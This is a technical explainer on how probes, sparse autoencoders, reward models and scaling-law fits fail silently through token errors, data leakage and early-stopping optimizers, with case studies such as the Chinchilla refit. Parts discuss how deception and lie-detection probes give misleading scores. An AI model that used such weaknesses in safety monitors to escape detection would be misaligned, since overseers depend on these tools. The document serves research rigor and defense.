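# Silent fitting failures in probes, sparse autoencoders, reward models and scaling laws

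## The four tools and what a silent fitting failure is

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and turns those numbers back into text. The numbers aren't labeled with concepts such as "deception" or "helpfulness", so safety researchers build measuring tools by fitting. They write a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and define a loss, which grows as the formula's output gets further from the data. A program called an optimizer then adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss.

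Four fitted tools supply much of the field's evidence. Probes test a model's internal state for a property such as deception. Sparse autoencoders break that state into parts that people hope to name. Reward models score answers, and developers train other models to earn high scores. Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will perform before anyone trains it. Any of the four can be wrong even when its loss falls, the software reports success and the headline score looks good.

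### Probes

A probe works on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or a piece of one). To build a deception probe, a researcher collects text in which the model deceives and text in which it is honest, runs all of it through the model and saves the activations. Each activation x gets a label y, 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. A linear probe then computes

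p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

which is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimize the average logistic loss:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every example has a log loss of about 0.69 per example. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. For example, if the probe gives a deceptive example a 0.01 probability of being deceptive, the loss is 4.6.

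In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind fitted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose a threshold above which the system can step in. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it uses far less compute than having a second language model read every conversation. The work informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

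A probe is usually scored by its accuracy on held-out examples or by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one (chance is 0.5). *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification, and concludes that the activations contain a detectable signal. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on neutral turns, the same probe caught 18.9% of the falsifying runs. Both numbers are correct, but someone who wanted to use the probe as an alarm would need the second.

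Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a high probe score shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. The labels are another weak point. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

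### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It starts from the observation that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts. On one hypothesis, called superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active at a time. An SAE tries to undo the packing. An encoder maps the activation x to a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation, as x̂, by adding up one direction for each active entry. Each entry, with its direction, is a latent. The simplest form of the loss is

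‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z. The number λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code.

The natural penalty would be a count of active latents, but that count stays the same under almost every tiny change in the weights, so it gives the optimizer no direction to move in. The penalty used instead is the sum of the latents' sizes. Barez and colleagues explain that training can lower this sum without making z sparser or changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. Designers typically prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

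In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens of text run through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The standard score is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It is 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Researchers then read the passages on which a latent is most active, name the latent, and conclude that the model has an internal feature for, say, legal terminology. This conclusion assumes that an accurate, sparse code must correspond to the model's own features, an assumption the loss does not test.

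### Reward models

The data for a reward model are comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, hired labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

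P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Fitting minimizes the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs, where w marks the response the labeler preferred and l the other one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is the same as the probe's, except that it uses the difference between two rewards instead of a weighted sum.

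A reward model's loss depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards. The InstructGPT team chose a zero point by shifting the rewards so that the labelers' own sample answers averaged zero.

Developers usually score a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher number. A perfect score is unattainable, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Developers then treat the reward model's output as a measure of quality and train a second model, the policy, to maximize it. The policy can end up writing responses unlike any that a labeler compared.

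### Scaling laws

Each data point for a scaling law is an entire training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal model would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of a finite model and the third the cost of finite training. The optimizer looks for the five values E, A, B, α and β that bring predicted and observed losses closest together, on a logarithmic scale and with a penalty that limits the pull of outliers.

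Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the fitted curve also gives the best split of a computing budget between size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute, whereas an influential 2020 estimate had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same computing budget as Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. Few scaling forecasts are tested this directly. Usually a team fits a curve to small runs and commits to one large run based on it.

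### What makes a failure silent

A silent fitting failure is a fit that is wrong for its purpose even though the loss, the software's messages and the usual score all look normal. The definition has to include the purpose because the same fit can work for one use and fail for another. For example, a probe that responds to the length of an answer may be an excellent length detector, but it fails if someone uses it to detect lies.

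A crash is different because the program stops and there is no result to misread. With visible non-convergence, the loss jumps about or levels off far too high, or the software warns that it ran out of steps. Ordinary sampling error is the chance variation that comes from testing on a finite number of examples. An error bar describes it, and more data of the same kind reduce it. Adding such data doesn't fix a silent failure, because it only narrows the error bar around the wrong quantity.

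Nobody has counted silent failures across the four tools. The closest figures are for the training of language models themselves. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system at Amazon that found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five newly released models. Of these, 32 were silent, with no error message and a falling loss. New models run new code, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often a probe or a reward model goes wrong. But the reason these failures were silent also applies to the four tools. A falling loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but not whether those are the right tokens.

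Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, formally defines a closely related problem, in which a system is failing, its measurements are indistinguishable from those of a healthy system, and no other signal in use flags the failure. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if some signal already available would have revealed the failure, and structural if none would. One more check is enough to detect the failure in the incidental case, while the structural case requires new data or an outside reference. The distinction depends on what counts as available. Bajaj classes a bug in a widely used training library as structural because it was found only when a contributor compared the code with a published specification, but anyone could have made that comparison earlier.

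### Where a fit can go wrong

A fit can fail at six points between the raw data and the final claim.

The inputs may be corrupt. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe that performed at chance when the start-of-text token was inserted twice. The optimizer may stop early and still report success, as happened with the five fitted numbers in the Chinchilla paper, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate. Or the optimizer may work correctly on a flawed objective, whose best solution is the wrong answer. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a popular shortcut for fitting scaling laws gives biased answers even on noiseless data.

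Many solutions may also fit equally well, which is called underspecification. The free constant in a reward model is a harmless example. Underspecification does harm when two reward models rank every training pair the same way but disagree about new responses. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, may then determine which model a team gets.

The score can mislead as well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, so that they had a ground truth to check against. In their more realistic setting all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, and three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features. (On real activations, SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.)

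The last problem is extrapolation, which means using a fit outside the range of its data. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions for held-out larger runs get worse as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs widens. Similarly, probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones.

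### An invented example

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. A researcher asks a language model each of 5,000 questions twice, once requesting an honest answer and once a deceptive one. The honest answers are 10 to 40 words long, while the deceptive ones include a cover story and are 60 to 120 words long. The researcher averages the model's activations over each answer, sets aside both answers to 1,000 of the questions for testing, and fits a linear probe to the rest.

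Everything looks healthy. The logistic loss starts at 0.69, falls smoothly to 0.03 and stays there. The software correctly reports that the optimizer has converged to the problem's best solution, which is unique because of a small penalty on large weights. Reruns with other seeds reach the same solution. No question appears in both the training and test data. The probe classifies 1,980 of the 2,000 test answers correctly, an accuracy of 99%, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way.

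Then a colleague fits a classifier whose only input is the number of words. It learns a cutoff of 50 words and classifies all 2,000 answers correctly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this accuracy the floor, meaning how well a declared set of simple inputs predicts the label. Because the floor is 100%, no probe score on this data could show that the activations contain any information about deception beyond answer length.

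The length classifier shows that the test could not distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects length, but it does not prove that this probe detects length. To separate the two properties, the researcher collects 200 one-line lies and 200 long honest explanations. The probe flags 9 of the lies and 190 of the explanations, so it classifies about 5% of the answers correctly.

A probe could plausibly learn to detect response length. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that a few components dominate activations averaged over a response, and that the first of them tracks response length. Real datasets have similar flaws. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected false answers by having models play characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the default assistant. The system prompt, the standing instruction that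 opens a conversation, therefore predicted the label perfectly. They note that several earlier lie detectors were trained on data with the same flaw. When they put both true and false answers under the character's prompt, many of the eight existing probes they tested failed.

Leakage of this kind is often partial. TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that six surface features, including word count, hedging and negation, separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.715. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on TruthfulQA therefore beats these surface features by only 0.035, even though it is well above the chance level of 0.5.

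A confound in the data can also matter less than feared. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a method that traces unfair responses to particular attention heads, small components inside a language model. In the data used to pick out the heads, response length predicted the fairness label well, with an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.996. The authors predicted that the heads would track length and that their link to the label would vanish. When they varied length by using different prompts, both predictions about the label failed, and which prompt a response came from explained more of the heads' score than either length or the label.

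## Errors in tokens, activations and data splits

A fit can converge normally on activations from the wrong tokens or the wrong layer. To produce a probe's inputs, a tokenizer converts text into tokens with integer ids, and the model turns the ids into activations. The researcher picks a layer and a token, or averages over several tokens, to get one vector per example, and then divides the examples into a training set and a test set. The fitting code accepts any vector of the right length, so a mistake at any of these steps can pass without an error message.

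### From text to tokens

Most language models use special tokens that never occur in ordinary writing. One of them, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, marks the start of a text. According to *In-Context Fixation* (2026), the tokenizer for Llama-3.2 adds this token automatically, the one for Pythia omits it by default, and Qwen3.5 has no such token. Developers have little reason to settle on one convention. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports similar test scores for models pretrained with and without the token (59.1% and 59.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for the models with more training). These scores don't show that a trained model will still work well when its input starts differently from its training texts.

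A chat template, the code that wraps a conversation in the model's special tokens, usually adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. If a researcher saves the template's output as text and then tokenizes it, the tokenizer may add a second BOS. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* warns about this and tells users to turn off automatic special tokens when they tokenize the saved text.

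Yu-Feng Yen made this mistake and reported it in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. Yen had a model split a biography into single claims, as some fact-checking systems do, and looked for claims in which the model had replaced a date in the text with one from its memory. Yen trained a probe on a different dataset, NQ-Swap, where a passage contradicts the model's knowledge, and tested whether it also flagged the replaced dates. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, with BOS duplicated, the AUROC was 0.534 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59). A reader would naturally have concluded that the probe doesn't transfer on Mistral.

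Removing the extra token changed both the AUROC and the layer that the procedure selected. The number of positive examples went from 76 to 82, presumably because the model writes the claims itself and wrote different ones. Yen ran no random baselines for Mistral and so does not interpret the corrected score, which leaves it unclear whether the probe works on that model. One extra token can have these effects because each token's activation depends on all the tokens before it, and because the extra token shifts every later token by one position.

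### From tokens to activations

The next choice is the layer, and it is easy to pick the wrong one because numbering conventions differ. The Hugging Face library returns a list of vectors for each token. Entry 0 is the embedding, the vector the model looks up before any layer has processed the token, and entry 1 is the output of the first layer. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) uses layers 15 to 23 to detect false answers, but it numbers the first layer after the embedding as 0, so its layer 15 is entry 16 in the library's list.

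Using activations from one layer too early or too late changes some results much more than others. When Sharma and colleagues fitted a separate detector at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC of neighboring layers between 14 and 20 differed by at most 0.012. Yen used the same model but trained the probe on one dataset and applied it to another. In a comparison of claims that replaced the stated year with claims that copied it, the AUROC was 0.60 at layer 18 and 0.91 at layer 19. An error of one layer would therefore change the reported finding, but random directions reached similar scores on this data, so it's possible that neither number reflects a real signal.

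The last entry in the list is on a different scale from the others. In the library version that Yen used, it holds the model's output after a final normalization step called RMSNorm. For a vector x with d entries, this step computes

x_i → g_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d)

where the g_i are weights that the model learned in training. Yen confirmed this in the library's source code and found that the average length of the activations fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, the last one.

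Most probes penalize large weights, so the change of scale can affect the fit. If every activation shrinks by a factor of 1.44 (393/273), the probe needs weights 1.44 times as large to give the same outputs, which makes the same squared penalty about twice as strict at the last layer. Standardizing each entry of the activations first removes this difference, but it doesn't undo the normalization's division of each example by its own size. This matters for Yen's results because the probe's highest AUROC, 0.98, came from layer 28. The study doesn't measure how much of that score, if any, is due to the normalization.

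The researcher also has to choose which token's activations to probe. Programs process texts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If the padding is on the right, the last position holds a real token only for the longest text. A probe that reads "the last token" then reads padding for most of its examples, unless the code accounts for it.

### Where a reward model reads its score

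The choice of token matters even more for a reward model, which computes a score at every token but uses only one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual code, which takes the score at the last non-padding token. If the program doesn't indicate which tokens are padding, the code takes the score at the last token in the row.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The paper's reward model takes its score from the end-of-sequence token. Training uses only that score, so there is no reason to expect the scores at other tokens to be meaningful. In one response, the end-of-sequence token had a score of 0.65, the question mark before it 0.24, and the word before that −1.83. Scores near the beginning were as low as −7.04.

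A common shortcut could make a program read the score at the wrong token. The code that Huang and colleagues describe finds the first padding token and steps back by one. Many programs also use the end-of-sequence token as padding. In those programs, the code would treat the real end of the response as padding and step back to the question mark, which scores 0.24. An error of two tokens would lower the score by 2.48. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is enough to turn a tie between two responses into a 92% predicted probability that the other response is preferred.

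Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate padding token, so their numbers come from a working model. A real bug would be dangerous mainly if training and scoring used different positions, because a reward model that is trained and scored at the same wrong position can learn to put its score there.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) gives a clearer before-and-after measurement of the effect of prompt wording. It uses JudgeBench, a test in which reward models have to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones. The test's knowledge questions end with an instruction to write the answer letter five times in a row. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters in the responses, without changing which responses were correct. The accuracy of a leading reward model from the company Skywork fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models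 lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points.

All five models depended somewhat on a piece of formatting. Wang suspects that the leading model's larger drop comes from training data that overlapped with the test, but Skywork didn't release the data. The test has only 154 questions, so the 13.6-point drop is 21 questions.

### Pairs that share everything but the label

Correct activations can still give a wrong score if the test set isn't separate from the training set, as in Yen's second error. NQ-Swap consists of pairs of examples that are nearly identical, except that the passage contradicts the model's knowledge in one and agrees with it in the other. Yen first split 852 activations from these pairs at random, which often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, the probe classified only 24.4% of the held-out activations correctly. When Yen kept both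 versions of each example on the same side of the split, the accuracy was 56%.

Leakage usually raises a score, so a drop to half of chance looks odd. Suppose that x is an activation from the training set and x + δ is its twin in the test set. Before the squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, the probe's output for the twin is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The first part is the output for the training version, which fitting has pushed toward that version's label, but the twin has the opposite label. The probe therefore gets the twin right only if w·δ is large enough to reverse the sign. This requires that swapping the passage moves the activations in roughly the same direction in many pairs. That common direction was evidently weak at layer 8, given the 56%. The probe also had more weights than training examples, so the optimizer could fit the labels using peculiarities of individual examples,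 which their twins share.

Suppose a probe repeats the label of a test example's twin if the twin is in the training set, and guesses otherwise. With 80% of the data in the training set, it would be wrong on about 80% of the test examples and right on half of the rest, so its accuracy would be about 10%. Yen's 24.4% lies between this and the 56% from the proper split.

Leakage lowers the score when related examples tend to have opposite labels and raises it when they tend to have the same label. An accuracy of 24% is low enough to notice, but at a layer with a stronger signal, the same leak might turn 75% into 65%, which would look like an ordinary, slightly disappointing result. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy from such a split should not be used to choose a layer.

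### Shared questions, people and duplicates

In most datasets related examples do tend to have the same label. Sharma and colleagues had language models answer each question ten times and trained detectors to tell the false answers from the correct ones. Some questions are harder than others, so a detector that recognizes a question already has a good idea of whether the answer is false. If 75% of the answers go into the training set at random, the probability that a question has answers on both sides is

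1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

The team compared this split with one that kept all the answers to a question together, using the same answers, labels and training procedure. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include HARP, an existing detector whose published code splits by answer, and LOTUS, the team's own detector.

| Test data | HARP, questions kept apart | HARP, questions shared | LOTUS, questions kept apart | LOTUS, questions shared |
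|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.677 | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| TyDiQA | 0.799 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.947 |

This is strong evidence because only the split changed. The training and test sets each stayed almost exactly the same size, so a reader couldn't tell from the reported sizes which split a paper had used.

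Putting different questions in the training and test sets isn't enough if questions in both sets are about the same person. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists. A small neural network that read a Llama model's activations had an AUROC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both sets. (The paper's running text gives 0.730 instead of 0.765.) The team's own detector, which measures how the model's preference between two answers changes when keywords are removed, had an AUROC of 0.917 with the random split and 0.908 with separate scientists. The random split therefore made the two methods look almost equally good, despite the wide gap between them on scientists absent from the training set.

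Tong and colleagues point out another difference between the two protocols. The lower score comes from cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, and the higher one comes from single held-out sets. This might explain some of the gap. But 0.139 seems large for such a change, and the other detector's score barely moved after a similar one, so the main cause is probably that some people appear in both the training and test data.

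Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate a score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a study of detectors of rule violations, 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. Removing those cases left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.962 against 0.956). The largest drop among the 19 domains that allowed the comparison was from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 of that domain's 200 test cases remained, 18 violations and 13 compliant cases. The standard error of an AUROC on so few cases is about 0.09. A drop of two standard errors in the worst of 19 domains could easily be chance, though the test is too small to rule out a real leak.

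Exact copies are the most extreme kind of overlap. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained versions of five language models to give correct or incorrect answers and fitted probes to distinguish the versions. As a control, Zolfaghari also trained two versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe that distinguished these two had an AUROC suspiciously close to 1.0.

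Zolfaghari found that some of the activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, or nearly so. Averaging over the tokens of short or formulaic answers can produce the same vector repeatedly, and the cross-validation had put copies on both sides of the split, so the probe could match a test vector to its copy in the training set. The control probe still scored 0.99 to 1.00 when all the copies were kept on the same side, so its high score didn't depend on the duplicates. It scored high because fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations whatever the training data are about. Keeping each question on one side of the split lowered the main probes' AUROC by at most 0.019.

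### Checking the inputs

The easiest check is to print the token ids of a few examples just before they enter the model and decode them back into text. A duplicated BOS token appears as the same id twice at the start. *In-Context Fixation* reports a similar check of the labels in its prompts, which found that each label was a single token in all four tokenizer families, though with different ids ("foo" is 17374 for Pythia and 15586 for Llama). For a reward model, it helps to print the last few tokens of a response next to their scores, as Huang and colleagues did. For activations, the average length of the vectors at each layer shows changes of scale like the one at the last layer of Qwen.

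A printout covers only one run, and templates can change between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends storing a hash of the formatted template with every run. A hash is a short string that changes if any character of the template does. The guide also recommends using the same code to format training and evaluation prompts.

Grouped splits, which keep related examples on the same side of the split, prevent the leaks that Yen, Sharma and colleagues, and Tong and colleagues measured. But the researcher has to decide which examples count as related, and a split by question would still have left the shared scientists on both sides. Sharma and colleagues add a second measure that compares only answers to the same question. A detector that has learned only which questions are hard gives all ten answers to a question the same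 score, so its AUROC on this measure is 0.5.

A search for duplicates can find overlap that remains after data is split by group. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for detecting leakage in biomedical data, describes an analysis that kept whole studies apart when splitting the data. The search still found 21,435 pairs of near-duplicate samples, because public datasets often contain the same samples under different studies. Text searches can also miss overlap. After an earlier Skywork dataset was found to overlap with RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Skywork removed the examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmark. Wang notes that such a filter misses paraphrased questions and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

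The last check is to reproduce a known value. Yen had lost the intermediate files of an earlier run and regenerated everything. The old probes, applied to the new Qwen activations, gave AUROCs within 0.03 of the earlier ones. An earlier Mistral AUROC of 0.397 did not reproduce, and Yen withdrew it. Agreement is less informative if both numbers come from the same code. With the duplicated BOS, the published Mistral probe and a newly trained one both scored 0.534. Catching that error would require a known value from code that tokenizes the text independently.

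## Optimizers that stop before the fit is done

Even with the right inputs, a fit can fail because the optimizer stops too soon. An optimizer computes the loss and its slope only at the points it tries, and it stops when another step seems unlikely to lower the loss by much. This happens at the bottom of the loss surface, but it can also happen on a nearly flat stretch far from the bottom, or almost anywhere if the loss is scaled down to very small numbers.

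### How an optimizer decides to stop

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula with L-BFGS-B, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the loss from its last few steps and uses it to choose the next one. SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')*, a documentation page for Python's standard scientific library, gives two stopping rules. The program stops as soon as one of them holds:

(f_k − f_{k+1}) / max(|f_k|, |f_{k+1}|, 1) ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻⁹

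largest |g_i| ≤ 10⁻⁵

Here f_k is the loss after step k, and g_i is the slope of the loss in parameter i. The program reports success in both cases, and reports a failure if it reaches its step limit, which is 15,000 by default.

The success message therefore means only that one of these inequalities holds. For losses below 1, the denominator in the first is always 1, so the rule tests absolute rather than relative improvement. The second rule uses an absolute threshold for every loss. SciPy's *fmin_l_bfgs_b* page describes the default for the first rule as "moderate accuracy" and lists a setting a million times stricter.

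Absolute tolerances make the result depend on the scale of the loss. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to 240 training runs, using an optimizer that stops when the slope of the loss falls below 0.00001 in every parameter. At some point, the summed loss has a slope of 0.0012 in its steepest parameter. This is 120 times the tolerance, so the optimizer continues. Averaging the loss instead leaves the minimum in the same place but divides the slope by 240, to 0.000005. This is half the tolerance, so the optimizer stops before reaching the minimum and reports success.

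### The Chinchilla fit

The loss in the Chinchilla fit was especially small. For each training run, let r be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed one. The penalty, called the Huber loss, is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ 0.001, and 0.001 · (|r| − 0.0005) otherwise.

A prediction that is 1% too high gets a penalty of only about 0.00001. Hoffmann's team then averaged these penalties over the runs instead of summing them.

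In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found a problem with the Chinchilla paper's fit without having the original data. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its point on one of the paper's scatter plots, and its loss from the point's color. The color scale has 256 steps, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with very little training data for their size, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

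| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | |

After the first version of the replication came out, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the error came from averaging the Huber loss, which had made the optimizer stop early. The team had run the optimizer from a grid of starting values and kept the best result, but this didn't help because every run stopped early.

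The SciPy defaults show how loose such a tolerance can be. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports an average Huber loss of about 0.000008 for a fit of the same formula to other training runs. The natural logs of the original and refitted values of B differ by 1.6. With a slope just under 10⁻⁵, a change that large in log B could change the average loss by 0.000016, twice the reported loss. The slope rule could therefore accept a value of B far from the best one.

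The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changed so much because it depends on the difference between the exponents α and β. For a compute budget C, this ratio is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)). With each tenfold increase in compute, it grows by 22% under the original values but falls by about 6% under the refitted ones.

The Chinchilla paper already showed the faulty fit disagreeing with the team's other two methods. For Gopher's computing budget, the fit gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, while the other methods gave 67 and 63 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues plausibly thought that the Huber loss was treating the smaller runs as outliers, and that the best model size grew more slowly at large budgets. They trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, so the faulty fit did little harm to the model. But other researchers reused the formula,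 and Epoch warns in its summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* that many of their results, including some of Epoch's own, may need revision.

A second error made the published formula fit even worse. The paper prints β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a run with 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding multiplies the data term B/D^β by (10¹¹)^0.0049, an increase of about 13%. Besiroglu's team calculated log-likelihoods, which are higher for a better fit, of 562 for the published values, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding caused most of the misfit, but the remaining gap of 42 is far too large to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶).

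### Error bars from fits that barely moved

Early stopping made the error bars much too narrow to show that the estimates were unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues used a bootstrap, refitting the formula to 100 random samples, each with 80% of the data, and taking the spread of the estimates as the uncertainty. Their main estimate was a = β/(α + β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Its 80% interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455.

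The refits gave similar results because the optimizer had stopped early in each of them too. The parameters stayed near their starting values whichever runs were in the sample, so the interval gave almost no information about the data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* ran its refits to convergence on 4,000 samples and found a standard error of 0.018 for a. This gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original interval. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would require 50² = 2,500 times as many training runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

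Readers could have suspected a problem from the paper alone. The other two methods gave 80% intervals of 0.488 to 0.502 and 0.462 to 0.534, and neither overlaps with 0.454 to 0.455. The refitted value, 0.513, is compatible with both. The refit also leaves much more uncertainty about large models. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, it is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Parameters that never leave their starting values are still a problem. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted several scaling formulas 900 times each with L-BFGS-B and compared the final parameters with the starting ones. Two of the formulas, the Kaplan law and the Droppo–Elibol law, each have a pair of scale coefficients whose search ranges span eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. These coefficients stayed within a millionth of a starting value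 in 183 of the Kaplan fits and 510 of the Droppo–Elibol fits, while the other parameters moved. The width of the ranges is a likely reason. If a coefficient is around 10¹², changing it by 1 has almost no effect on the predicted loss, so the slope with respect to it is close to zero wherever the optimizer starts.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used an averaged Huber loss with SciPy's default settings, which they describe as common practice. On four datasets, the resulting fits had losses between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible.

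### Latents that stop learning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually trains for a preset number of steps, so no stopping rule ends the fit early. But some of its latents can stop learning while the rest continue. In a standard SAE, latent i has the value

z_i = max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

If w_i·x + b_i is negative for every activation x in the data, the latent is always zero. Small changes to w_i or b_i leave it at zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero and the optimizer doesn't change them. Researchers call such a latent dead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), monthly notes by the AI company's interpretability team, reports that more than half the latents in very large SAEs can easily be dead. The team attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which pushes active latents toward zero and can kill a latent before training has found a useful direction for it.

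An SAE's reconstruction score may hardly change when most of its latents are useless. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda reproduced an earlier Anthropic SAE and found that about 60% of his latents fired less than once in 10,000 tokens. Those he looked at had no clear meaning, and removing all the rare latents lowered the score only from 92% to 91%. A histogram of how often each latent fired made the problem obvious, because the rare latents formed a separate cluster. Their encoder weights also pointed in almost the same direction.

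In January 2024 Anthropic proposed a remedy called ghost gradients, an extra loss term that works only on dead latents. A latent counted as dead if it had not fired for 2 million tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
2. Run only the dead latents, with exp(w_i·x + b_i) in place of max(0, w_i·x + b_i). The exponential always has a slope, so the optimizer can change the weights again.
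3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Add the squared difference between this output and the residual to the loss, after scaling it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error.

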